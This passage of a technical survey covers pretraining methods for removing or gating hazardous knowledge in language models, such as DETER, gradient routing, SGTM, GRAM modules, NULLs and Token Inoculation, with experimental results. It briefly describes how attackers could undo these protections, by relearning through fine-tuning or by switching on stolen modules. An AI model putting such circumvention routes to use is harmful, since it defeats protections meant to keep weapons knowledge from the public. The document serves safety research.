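Filtering discards unwanted text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) instead trains the model against some of it, alternating ordinary pretraining with steps that raise the loss on that text. The forget domain is again medicine.

1. A classifier ranks the documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked ones until 20 per cent of the tokens are gone.
2. The most medical of the removed documents, amounting to 5 per cent of the original tokens, become the suppression set.
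3. The model trains normally on the remaining 80 per cent. With *θ* for the weights and *η* for the learning rate, an ordinary step is roughly *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*, where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss.
4. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step on the suppression set with the sign reversed: *θ* ← *θ* + *cη*∇*L*. The constant *c* sets the strength and was 5 in most of the main experiments.

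The extra steps add about 2 per cent to the compute. Memory use rises by a third to a half, because the optimiser (the program that turns gradients into weight changes) stores running averages of past gradients, and DETER needs a separate set for each kind of step. When the two kinds of step shared their averages in a model with 113 million weights, the loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. The loss on medical papers also rose much further, but nearly all of that extra effect vanished in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

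Raising the loss on unwanted text without a definite target tends to damage useful knowledge in a finished model, but it works surprisingly well during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi tried six alternatives, including one that aims for equal probabilities like MaxEnt, and none offered a better trade-off between general ability and resistance to relearning. They suggest that the ordinary training steps between suppression steps keep repairing useful knowledge, so the suppression steps don't need a target.

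### What DETER costs in retained knowledge

The table shows how much the loss on correct answers rose in models with about a billion weights, compared with an unfiltered model. A large rise is good for medicine and bad for the other subjects.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
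| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

DETER damaged the model's knowledge of medicine far more than document filtering did, and its knowledge of biology only slightly more. It also made medicine harder to relearn than any other method did. The 0.59 rise in biology loss means that the model gave each token of a correct biology answer only about 55 per cent of its former probability, although Glarou and Jaggi call the damage to retained knowledge limited. Filtering accounts for most of that drop, since it alone lowers the figure to 64 per cent.

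Token filtering seems less effective here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. It removed more medical knowledge than document filtering did, but it damaged biology knowledge in about the same proportion. The two results are compatible, because Rathi and Radford compared filters at equal medical loss and Glarou and Jaggi did not.

DETER raised the biology loss less in larger models. At 113 million weights the increase was 1.01, more than with any other method. It fell to 0.73 at 224 million and 0.70 at 521 million. The further fall to 0.59 in the largest model is harder to interpret because Glarou and Jaggi reduced *c* from 5 to 3 for that model. In the model with 521 million weights, delaying DETER until 60 per cent of the way through pretraining made medicine somewhat harder to relearn but raised the biology loss by 1.02.

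Classifier errors are also more harmful than in ordinary filtering. If a paper on plant genetics is wrongly put in the suppression set, the model trains against its contents instead of just missing them. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalised toxic words instead of masking them, so they restricted the penalty to text that was almost certainly toxic. Glarou and Jaggi likewise set a strict threshold for the suppression set. On labelled test documents, 94 per cent of those above the threshold were medical, but about half of all the medical documents fell below it. Those documents are not directly suppressed, so the method depends on the effect spreading to topics that the chosen documents don't cover.

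## Confining knowledge to weights that are deleted after training

Filtering does not remove hazardous text that its classifier misses. Gradient routing keeps all the text in the training data. The developer reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject, lets labelled text on that subject update only the reserved weights, and sets those weights to zero when training ends.

The same labels could be used to filter the training data, which is much simpler. The reason to reserve weights instead is that they also seem to absorb much of what the model learns from hazardous text that nobody labelled.

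### Expand, route, ablate

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In each training step, an error signal travels backwards from the model's output through its layers, and a weight's gradient depends on the signal that reaches it. Gradient routing multiplies the signal at chosen points by a mask, which can differ from token to token. A mask of 1 lets the signal through and 0 stops it. The method doesn't change the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, so the whole network still helps to predict every token.

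Their procedure for removing knowledge has three steps.

1. *Expand.* The developer adds extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. *Route.* The model trains from scratch on everything. On chosen tokens in forget-domain text, the original neurons in those layers learn more slowly than usual, not at all, or even in reverse, while the extra neurons learn normally.
3. *Ablate.* The developer deletes the extra neurons, then fine-tunes the model very briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

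They tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget domain was any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They labelled only some of these stories and treated the others as harmless. When every forest story was labelled, filtering held up best against retraining on 64 forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, both before and after retraining. With half of them labelled, the rise was about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering, according to the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. Routing also raised the loss on all the other stories, and this increase grew with the amount of text that went through the mask.

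In a larger test, on a subject closer to CBRN, Cloud and colleagues used a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed just 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons initially raised the model's loss more on general web text (by 1.94) than on WMDP's biology papers (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, and simulated a small attack by retraining it on two of the biology papers. After this, the loss was 0.03 above its original level on web text and 0.18 above it on biology. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the effect had spread to unrouted words. The effect was small, since a rise of 0.18 means that the model gave correct tokens about 17 per cent less probability on average than before.

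### Absorption

Labelling just 20 tokens affects a model's knowledge of biology in general, and labelling half the forest stories affects how the model learns from the other half. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their explanation, labelled text first builds features in the reserved weights that are useful for the whole subject. These features then help the model predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves little error for the rest of the network to learn from.

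This could work because the reserved weights, by helping to predict the correct token, shrink the error signal that trains the general weights. At the correct token's output score, the signal has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. If the general weights alone would give the correct word in a virology paper a probability of 0.2, the signal is 0.8. If the reserved weights raise that probability to 0.9, the signal falls to 0.1.

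If this explanation is right, the reserved weights must be active when the model reads unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues happened to test this with DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own MLP and uses only one at a time. The forest MLP was switched off for unlabelled forest stories, so the general MLP had to learn them. Unless every forest story was labelled, deleting the forest MLP made the model better at predicting forest stories.

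Absorption can also extend to words that were not labelled. In one model trained to store the token "California" in one number in the list that passes through its layers, that number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues refined the method into selective gradient masking (SGTM). In every layer, they reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the MLP's 2,048 or 4,096 neurons (depending on the model), along with the weights into and out of them. The developer's classifier sorts the training text into three groups, labelling only the documents it can classify with high confidence.

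| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Whole network | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled harmless | Reserved weights set to zero | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All weights |

For labelled hazardous text, the training program computes the gradients of all the weights, then sets those of the general weights to zero before the update. Unlabelled text can update all the weights, which allows absorption. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

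SGTM switches off the reserved weights on harmless text, so the general weights are regularly trained to work without them. This addresses a problem that Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found in a simpler kind of gradient masking, which kept the whole network active and masked only the updates. Because the reserved neurons were always active during training, the general neurons came to depend on them, even though the two sets learned from different text. Deleting the reserved neurons then damaged the model, and the damage grew with longer training. The same dependence may be why the model with 0.7 billion weights needed repair.

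SGTM also masks at a different place. Write *x* for an MLP's input, *W*₁ and *W*₂ for its two matrices, *a* for the neuron values between them and *y* for the output. Leaving out the non-linear function, the gradients are

gradient of *W*₂ = (error signal at *y*) × *a*ᵀ

gradient of *W*₁ = (error signal at *a*) × *x*ᵀ

The original method masks the gradient of the activations by setting the error signal at *a* to zero for the general neurons. This stops hazardous text from updating those neurons' part of *W*₁, but not their part of *W*₂, whose gradient doesn't depend on the error signal at *a*. The mask also distorts what all earlier layers learn, including in their reserved weights, because the error signal has to pass through *a* to reach them. SGTM leaves the error signal intact and masks the gradients of the weights themselves, so it can block updates to the general neurons' parts of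 both matrices without affecting other weights.

The earlier method also masked only some layers. A reader who replied to the forum post expected gradients to flow back through the reserved weights, so that the layers before them would also learn hazardous knowledge. SGTM masks every layer, but in its Spanish experiment the table that converts tokens into numbers still learned from both languages.

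When the task was to remove biology knowledge, a model trained with the original method finished at roughly the level that a model trained on filtered data had reached after a fifth of its training.

### Removing Spanish as the labels get worse

The experiment with English and Spanish stories used a model with 64 million weights and 1.2 billion tokens of text. With perfect labels, all the Spanish and a quarter of the English carried a label. Shilov and colleagues then moved more and more of the Spanish into the unlabelled group and compared the results with those of a filter that missed the same stories.

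The filtered models learned Spanish from even a small number of missed stories. With SGTM, the loss on Spanish declined much more slowly as labelling errors increased. When 1 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled, the loss ended almost as high as in a model trained on perfectly filtered data. SGTM also beat the original form of gradient routing in both languages at every error rate tested.

The model's English suffered, though. It finished about where the filtered model had been after 80 per cent of its training.

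They also varied both kinds of labelling error together, adding English stories wrongly labelled as Spanish. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did unless the classifier caught all of it. Its lead was greatest when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 per cent of the Spanish, while its disadvantage in English was greatest when the classifier was accurate. A developer with a very good filter would therefore gain the least from SGTM and lose the most. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist, with its reported recall of 98 per cent, would be such a filter.

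To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels, ran it on new stories with all masking turned off, and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights:

relative gradient = |∇*θ*| / |*θ*|

Spanish stories mostly updated the reserved weights, and English stories mostly updated the general ones. Spanish also produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English did. Absorption predicts both results. But in the general weights, the gradients from Spanish were nearly as large as those from English, and if absorption protects these weights, the gradients from Spanish should be much smaller. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, which could well be right, but they did not measure direction. Roland and colleagues, who rely on absorption in their own version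 of gradient routing, say that nobody has yet investigated absorption directly and confirmed it.

The leakage results are better evidence, because they measure how much Spanish the model could still predict after ablation. In the model with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as model size increased across four sizes, the smallest of which had 8 million weights. Every model had the same number of reserved neurons, so the reserved share of each MLP shrank from an eighth to a thirty-second as leakage fell.

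If the trend continued, SGTM would tolerate more missed documents in larger models. Filters, by contrast, may have to miss an ever smaller fraction of bad documents, because research on data poisoning cited by Shilov and colleagues found that the number needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and their training sets grow. But the SGTM trend covers only an eightfold range of model sizes, and the largest model is about a hundredth the size of the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data.

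### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Spanish made up about 60 per cent of the tokens in that experiment and is easier to isolate than a scientific subject. The Wikipedia experiment is more realistic in both respects. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic. The forget domain was biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens. The researchers added no artificial labelling errors because the labels were already imperfect. For instance, an article on a disease might be labelled as medicine but contain a good deal of biology.

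The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models trained more on the remaining subjects.

They expressed the results as a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

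| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge. Its model predicted biology articles about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1 per cent of the compute, compared with 4 or 5 per cent for the filters. Undoing SGTM took as much fine-tuning as undoing the strict filter. Repeating the experiment with military history and warfare as the forget domain gave much the same results.

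A developer would probably look first at the 5 per cent penalty on general knowledge (the paper also gives it as 6), because it applies to the whole training run. This figure is only a rough estimate. The weak filter freed less than 4 per cent of the training for other subjects, yet it appears to have improved general knowledge by 10 per cent, so the conversion from loss to compute could easily be off by several points. A developer choosing between SGTM and a filter would also have to count the filter's gain. SGTM's shortfall against the weak filter is about 14 per cent.

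The middle column is harder to interpret. As Shilov and colleagues emphasise, SGTM kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, while learning less biology from them than the weak filter did. But the weak filter kept far more of those subjects than SGTM. Absorption may partly explain this. If the reserved weights take in unlabelled biology, they will probably also take in some medicine and chemistry, which the developer then deletes along with the biology.

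Cloud and colleagues argued that a filter might have to remove so much general biology that the model became useless at the subject, whereas gradient routing could in principle isolate a narrower set of abilities. They claimed only that this might lessen the trade-off. The Wikipedia result gives them some support, since SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter at any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. But that comparison includes checkpoints from the middle of training. Among the finished models, someone who wanted to keep medicine and could tolerate slightly more biology knowledge would choose the weak filter.

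### Whether it beats filtering

The forum post claims in its title that gradient routing is better than filtering. It argues that a model trained on mislabelled text containing dangerous facts can use the copy already in the reserved weights, so it doesn't need to store another one elsewhere. The post acknowledges that this assumes the reserved weights are large enough to hold the knowledge. One reply objected that a company building frontier models will care most about performance, where filtering does better, and that routing's real advantage is that it remains usable when good labels are too hard to get.

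The experiments mostly support the reply. When labels were imperfect, routing removed more knowledge than filtering in every experiment described here. Shilov and colleagues do not expect SGTM to outperform filtering with perfect labels, because they want a model that behaves as if it had never seen the forget-domain text, and perfect filtering already produces one.

Roland and colleagues made the largest such comparison, using models with 800 million weights. Their hazardous domains (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language as a stand-in) contained only 1 per cent as much text as the main data. They labelled half the data and let unlabelled text update all the weights, as SGTM does. Routing did better than filtering, with a compute ratio on the forget domains of 0.60 after ablation, against 0.85. But 0.60 is still high, even allowing for what general English and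 science contribute, and the result is much less impressive than the leakage figures for Spanish.

In both papers the missing labels were mostly missing at random, which makes absorption easier. If a classifier misses a random half of virology papers, the half it catches covers the same topics, so the reserved weights will still learn most of the relevant knowledge. Real classifiers tend to miss whole topics instead. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) also distinguishes random label noise from the systematic blind spots in its own experiments. The tests with "California" and the 20 virology tokens suggest that absorption can spread to related material, but neither measured whether it would cover a blind spot in a CBRN classifier.

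Shilov and colleagues also did not compare SGTM with the token filtering that Rathi and Radford developed. The filters in the Wikipedia experiment could only delete whole articles, and SGTM's advantage there might shrink or disappear against a token-level filter.

The evidence for SGTM consists only of loss measurements, because the models were too small to be tested usefully on WMDP. CBRN text would also be much rarer in a training corpus than biology is in Wikipedia. Perhaps 1 per cent of the documents in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus contained even the harmless knowledge that WMDP tests. With fewer labelled examples, the reserved weights might specialise later or less completely, which could weaken absorption because it depends on early specialisation.

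The 2026 paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward) used gradient routing on models with 8 and 32 billion weights, compared with at most 5 billion before. But it routed updates into small adapters attached to a finished model, so its results don't show whether knowledge from pretraining would stay in the weights where the developer put it.

### Memorisation sinks

Ghosal and colleagues raised a second problem with gradient masking that SGTM doesn't solve. If certain text can update only the reserved neurons, the general neurons don't learn the useful things in that text, such as grammar and ordinary science. In their test, the masked model had a much higher loss than a normally trained one even before they deleted anything.

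Their alternative lets the general neurons learn from everything. They wanted instead to remove the word-for-word memory of documents that occur many times in the training data, which can cause privacy and copyright problems. In each MLP, 70 per cent of the neurons are shared and the rest form a pool of "sinks". Each document has an identifier that switches on the same sinks, about a third of the pool, every time the document comes up.

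General patterns recur across many documents, so training keeps reinforcing them in the shared neurons. The exact wording of a single document isn't reinforced in this way, and later documents partly overwrite it. They overwrite it less in the sinks, because those neurons are switched off for most other text. The memorised wording therefore accumulates in the sinks, and the developer deletes all of the sinks after training.

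In a small model trained 128 times on each of 100 stories, deleting the sinks raised the loss on those stories from almost zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that hadn't memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories, with no loss of general ability compared with ordinary training. The method still worked when about 10 per cent of the identifiers were wrong, but worked much less well at 50 per cent.

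This approach is less promising for weapons knowledge. The sinks store what is specific to one document, but a model learns a fact about viruses that appears in hundreds of papers as it would any other general pattern, and would probably store it in the shared neurons. A follow-up, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), ties the sinks to the source of a text, so that a developer can delete what the model learned from that source alone. It deliberately gives related sources unrelated sets of neurons. That would suit a publisher that wants its books removed from a model, but a developer trying to remove virology would have to identify every source that covers it.

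Ghosal and colleagues suggest assigning neurons by topic instead. Shilov and colleagues tried something close to this on the Wikipedia task, using a version of SGTM that masks only the first matrix of each MLP and lets biology text update the rest of the network. This version kept more general knowledge than full SGTM, but at the same level of general knowledge, it removed less biology knowledge than full SGTM or either of the filters.

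## Switching knowledge on for approved users

Some people need the knowledge that a developer wants to keep from the public. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that wants a model with knowledge of advanced virology, while everyone else gets a model without it. A filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge, so the developer would have to train a second model for the laboratory, and a third if a nuclear physics institute needed different knowledge. Training several versions of the most capable models would cost too much.

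Developers currently give vetted users a different model or looser safeguards. Roland and colleagues object that this tiered access is too coarse, because a user gets either everything the model can do or a model that is weaker at everything. In July 2026 their team, from AE Studio and Anthropic, published an alternative called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). It gives each sensitive subject its own small module, which the provider can switch on or off for each user.

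### How GRAM works

GRAM adds several small MLPs, the modules, alongside the ordinary MLP in each layer, which Roland and colleagues call the core MLP. If *h* is the list of numbers entering the MLPs, their combined output is

output = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *m*ₙ*E*ₙ(*h*)

where *E*₁ is the core MLP, the other *E*s are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The core MLP is always on. The attention heads and all other shared weights also count as part of the core.

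The training text comes in batches, and each batch is either general text or text on one of the sensitive subjects.

| Batch | Active during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, and sometimes one random module | Everything active |
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module every time, core only sometimes |

Three settings control the details:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that the core learns from a batch on a sensitive subject.
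- Core robustness is the probability that a general batch also switches on a random module.
- The auxiliary factor sets how often text on a sensitive subject comes up, compared with its natural share of the data. If it comes up more often, the model sees less general text, so that the total compute stays the same.

Roland and colleagues set the auxiliary spread to 0.5 in their main experiment on real data, so the core learned from about half of the virology batches. Anthropic's summary simplifies this by describing the core as frozen whenever the model trains on virology. A higher spread improves the model but weakens the isolation. On children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 increased the compute ratio (the share of a baseline's training that gives the same loss) from 0.90 to 0.97 on general text and from 0.88 to 1.04 on subjects with their module switched on. It also increased the ratio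 from 0.69 to 0.89 on subjects with their module switched off.

The core robustness setting keeps the core from depending on the modules, a problem Ghosal and colleagues had found in simpler gradient masking. At a setting of 0, the modules were never trained on general text, and switching one on lowered the general compute ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. At 1, the core was never trained on general text without the modules, and the ratio fell to 0.79 when they were all off. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 with one module on or all of them off.

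After training, the provider chooses which modules to use for each deployment. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 configurations from one training run, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. Roland and colleagues tested six of these configurations: all modules off, each module on alone, and all modules on.

A module can also be partly on. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on its subject rose smoothly with that number, while performance on general text stayed the same. They suggest this for users who need partial access. However, a half-strength module probably makes the model worse at the whole subject, so it wouldn't let a provider offer the virology behind vaccines while withholding the virology behind weapons.

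### The test on children's stories

In the first experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights on 2 million children's stories covering 48 topics. They gave modules to four topics, chosen alphabetically, which were deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The other 44 topics made up the general data. For comparison, they also trained five filtered models, one on the general stories alone and four on the general stories plus one of the four topics each.

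They also tested two rival modular designs. In the first, the developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and trains a separate LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. The provider adds an adapter when a user is approved for that subject. The second is DEMix, which has a separate MLP for each subject but no shared core MLP.

The table shows compute ratios. A good method has high numbers in the first two columns and a low number in the third.

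| Method | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM nearly matched the filtered models in every column. The ratios on removed topics are high because most of any story is ordinary English, so the difference is easier to see in what the model writes. Given the opening of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module on, and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

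Roland and colleagues blame DEMix's poor results on uneven amounts of data. An MLP trained only on alien stories has to learn basic English from a small fraction of the text. This explains the low score on the four special topics, but not the score of 0.25 on general stories, which covered 44 of the 48 topics. Their implementation of DEMix may therefore be partly at fault. They didn't test DEMix on real data.

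GRAM also worked with more modules. Roland and colleagues increased the number of special topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their combined share of the text at 20 per cent. The compute ratio stayed around 0.9 on general stories and on topics switched on. On topics switched off, it ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74, rising slightly as each topic's share of the text shrank.

### The test on virology and nuclear physics

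The second experiment used models with 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp each had a module. Lisp, a little-used programming language, stood in for specialised code. Each subject had only about 40 million tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the total. Because the core data included general papers, the model could learn how papers are laid out without the modules, so any difference between modules on and off should reflect the subject matter.

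Both GRAM and the LoRA adapters roughly matched filtering on general text, switched-on subjects and switched-off subjects. With its module fully on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology papers, compared with 0.95 for the LoRA adapter. GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did.

In a few sentences that Roland and colleagues chose as illustrations, switching off a module mostly affected how well the model predicted specialist words. In the nuclear physics example, "fission" and "scission" became harder to predict, while predictions for the ordinary words around them barely changed.

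Filtering took five training runs to produce five versions of the model, each of which the provider would have to store and run separately. GRAM produced all five in one run, with the same compute as training an ordinary model. Each of its four modules was a tenth the size of the core MLP, so storing them all added 40 per cent to the MLP weights, but running the model with one subject switched on added only 10 per cent.

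Roland and colleagues measured general performance on their whole mixture of web pages, code and papers, but did not report a separate result for the rest of biology. That omission matters a great deal to biologists, because Shilov and colleagues had found that deleting a biology module also removed some knowledge of medicine and chemistry. When a provider switches off virology, the model could likewise lose some immunology or genetics, and an average over general text would hardly show the loss. The virology module also holds the harmless parts of its subject, so a vaccine researcher without approval would lose those too.

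### Where GRAM does better than LoRA adapters

GRAM and the LoRA adapters were nearly equal on the main test, but they differed when Roland and colleagues switched on every subject at once. GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with more than one on. The LoRA adapters interfered with one another, and performance fell on every subject. A provider using adapters could therefore have trouble serving a laboratory that needed both virology and nuclear physics.

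Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for the difference. One possibility is that GRAM sometimes switches on a random module during training on general text, which may reduce each module's effect on unrelated text. The type of module doesn't seem to matter. In models with 100 million weights, adapters and small MLPs gave about the same results on the main measures.

GRAM also did better than both LoRA and filtering when half of the training data had no labels. In models with 400 million weights, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods, which treat unlabelled text as general text. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's lead to absorption. On general text, GRAM's compute ratio was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

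However, this test covered only the model with every module switched off. To make GRAM work well with missing labels, Roland and colleagues shrank each module to 1.25 per cent of the baseline MLP, an eighth of its usual relative size. They didn't report how well the model performed with these smaller modules switched on. The result is good evidence that GRAM can protect the public version when labels are missing, but an approved laboratory also needs the virology module to work.

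LoRA has a practical advantage that these tests don't measure. A developer can train a new adapter or replace a faulty one without repeating pretraining, provided the underlying model was filtered for that subject. With GRAM, the developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining. But the experiment used little text per subject and went through it only once, which Roland and colleagues say favours LoRA. An adapter might not have enough capacity to learn a subject from much more text. In a forum post about the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that two isolated experiments can't establish that GRAM is better in general.

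### Larger models forget more but still know more

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and increased the training text in proportion. They kept virology switched on and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to filtering's at every size, and the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell for all three methods as the models grew.

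Their explanation is that a small model improves on nuclear physics papers mainly by learning general English, which it can get from any text. A larger model has already learned the English, so more of its improvement comes from physics that only the physics papers contain. Removing those papers therefore leaves the larger model further behind an ordinary model of the same size.

The larger model is still better at nuclear physics than the smaller one, as Roland and colleagues point out. Suppose the compute ratio on a removed subject is 0.7 at 50 million weights and 0.5 at 5 billion. The small model does as well on that subject as an ordinary model of its size trained on about 0.7 billion tokens. The large one does as well as an ordinary model of its size trained on about 50 billion, so it will be much better at the subject. An attacker cares how much help the model can give, not how far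 it has fallen behind a version that nobody can get. The trend shows that removal keeps working in larger models, but not that those models are safe.

The results for the largest models are also less certain. Roland and colleagues trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion weights, and GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology at 5 billion. They attribute this to a change in how the training program combined gradients. The earlier procedure weakened the modules, so they compensated by showing the model text on sensitive subjects three or four times as often as normal. At 5 billion weights they corrected the procedure but kept the extra text. In a separate test at 200 million weights, the correction raised the compute ratio on subjects that were switched on from 0.75 to 1.11, while the ratio on removed subjects hardly changed (0.70 and 0.69). The unexpected result therefore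 gives little reason to doubt the removal, but how well GRAM performs with a module on at 5 billion weights is still partly uncertain.

### What GRAM has yet to show

Nobody has yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant. After pretraining, developers normally train a model to follow instructions and then train it further with rewards. Roland and colleagues tested neither step, and say that this training could either strengthen or erode the separation. If the virology module is on during instruction training, the core may learn some virology from the examples. If the module is off, it may not work properly with the changed core when the provider switches it on again.

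GRAM is also untested at frontier scale, and adding it to a real training system would take considerable work. All the results measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show whether an approved virologist would get better answers or whether an attacker would get worse ones. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

GRAM can protect against both kinds of attacker, as long as the provider handles the modules differently in each case. If an attacker can only send prompts, the provider only has to keep the module off, since no prompt can switch it on. Before an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the modules. A thief who stole the complete weights from a provider would also get the modules and could switch them all on. The provider also has to vet users carefully and protect their accounts, because anyone who takes over an approved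 laboratory's account gets access to the virology knowledge that the laboratory is approved to use.

A related project uses mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and the model uses only a few for each token. Krishna Patel, mentored by Alec Radford, used gradient routing to confine medical knowledge to certain experts. According to the funding proposal, Manifund's *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, deleting the medical experts from a model with 1.2 billion weights left it no better at medicine than an ordinary model trained with 1/250,000 of the compute. Loss on other subjects rose by less than 0.02, and restoring performance on medical exam questions took about 500 million tokens of fine-tuning.

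These results would be remarkable, but they come from a funding proposal that lacks the detail needed to check them. The factor of 250,000 dropped to 62,500 after Patel recalibrated the model's output for medical text, so part of the original effect came from badly calibrated probabilities. If the ordinary models' size grew in proportion to their training text, one with 1/250,000 of the compute would have only about 2.4 million weights, which is too small for a very meaningful comparison. The work on virology and nuclear knowledge was still planned when Patel wrote the proposal.

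### Natively Unlearnable LLMs

GRAM works with a few broad subjects. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, by Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, describes NULLs, a design that can switch off millions of separate sources. The design builds on the researchers' memorisation sinks and is meant for removing a text after a copyright or privacy complaint, rather than serving approved users.

Each MLP again has shared neurons and a pool of sinks. Each source's name seeds a random-number generator that selects which sinks are active for that source. To make the model forget a source, the provider stops using that source's combination of sinks.

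The main test used a model with a billion weights and treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were active for any one article. Ghosal and colleagues tested the model on facts from the articles by comparing the probabilities it gave to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones. When they replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar other article, the model lost most facts that appeared only in the first article but kept those that also appeared in others. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same. NULLs also matched an ordinary model on four general tests, averaging 56.0 per cent against 55.5.

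For weapons knowledge, NULLs has the same drawback as memorisation sinks, because facts that appear in many papers would tend to end up in the shared neurons. Those neurons learn from all the training text, whereas GRAM limits how often its core learns from virology text.

Permanent deletion article by article would also be difficult. Setting one article's sinks to zero removes 100 of the 8,000 in each layer. Since articles share sinks, deleting 500 articles would remove about 99.8 per cent of the sinks, along with most of what the model had learned from single articles on other subjects. A developer could switch the 500 articles off without this damage, but anyone with the weights could switch them on again.

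Broader sources would avoid some of these problems. In a second test, Ghosal and colleagues sorted web text into 5,000 groups by topic and made the seven Harry Potter books another group. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted their text about as well as a model that had never trained on them. Given the first words of the series, it wrote about a city council meeting. It also resisted adversarial prompts and retraining about as well as the model that had never seen the books. But both models could have learned about Harry Potter from the rest of the web text. The equivalent for virology would be a model that had never read one collection of papers but might still know much of their contents.

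NULLs therefore suits a developer who must honour removal requests, including those from people worried that clever prompts could extract their text. It could also, in principle, give a laboratory access to a private collection of documents. But the provider would need a way to pick the right sinks for each question, because in the tests the researchers already knew which source the answer came from.

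### Token Inoculation

Another method, Token Inoculation, leaves all the hazardous knowledge in the model and controls access with a special token. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it is absent. Lee and colleagues at NAVER AI Lab (not the team that developed UNDO) published the method in July 2026.

To decide which sentences to mark, they compared laboratory work on organisms with clinical medicine. They used a small language model to turn sentences about each into lists of numbers, then took the difference between the two averages:

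**a** = (average for laboratory sentences) − (average for clinical sentences)

Any other sentence's score is the cosine similarity between its list and **a**. The token goes before every sentence that scores above a threshold. At the threshold they preferred, the token marked about 40 per cent of the sentences in the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. Marking fewer sentences left more of the hazardous answers available, and marking more made the model worse at ordinary virology.

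They then fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token followed by an answer, 500 of the same questions with no token and a refusal, and about 7,000 harmless examples. The table below shows results for a model with 14 billion weights. The second and third rows show the same model with and without the token.

| Version | WMDP biology: correct | WMDP biology: refused | MMLU virology: correct | MMLU virology: refused |
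|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |
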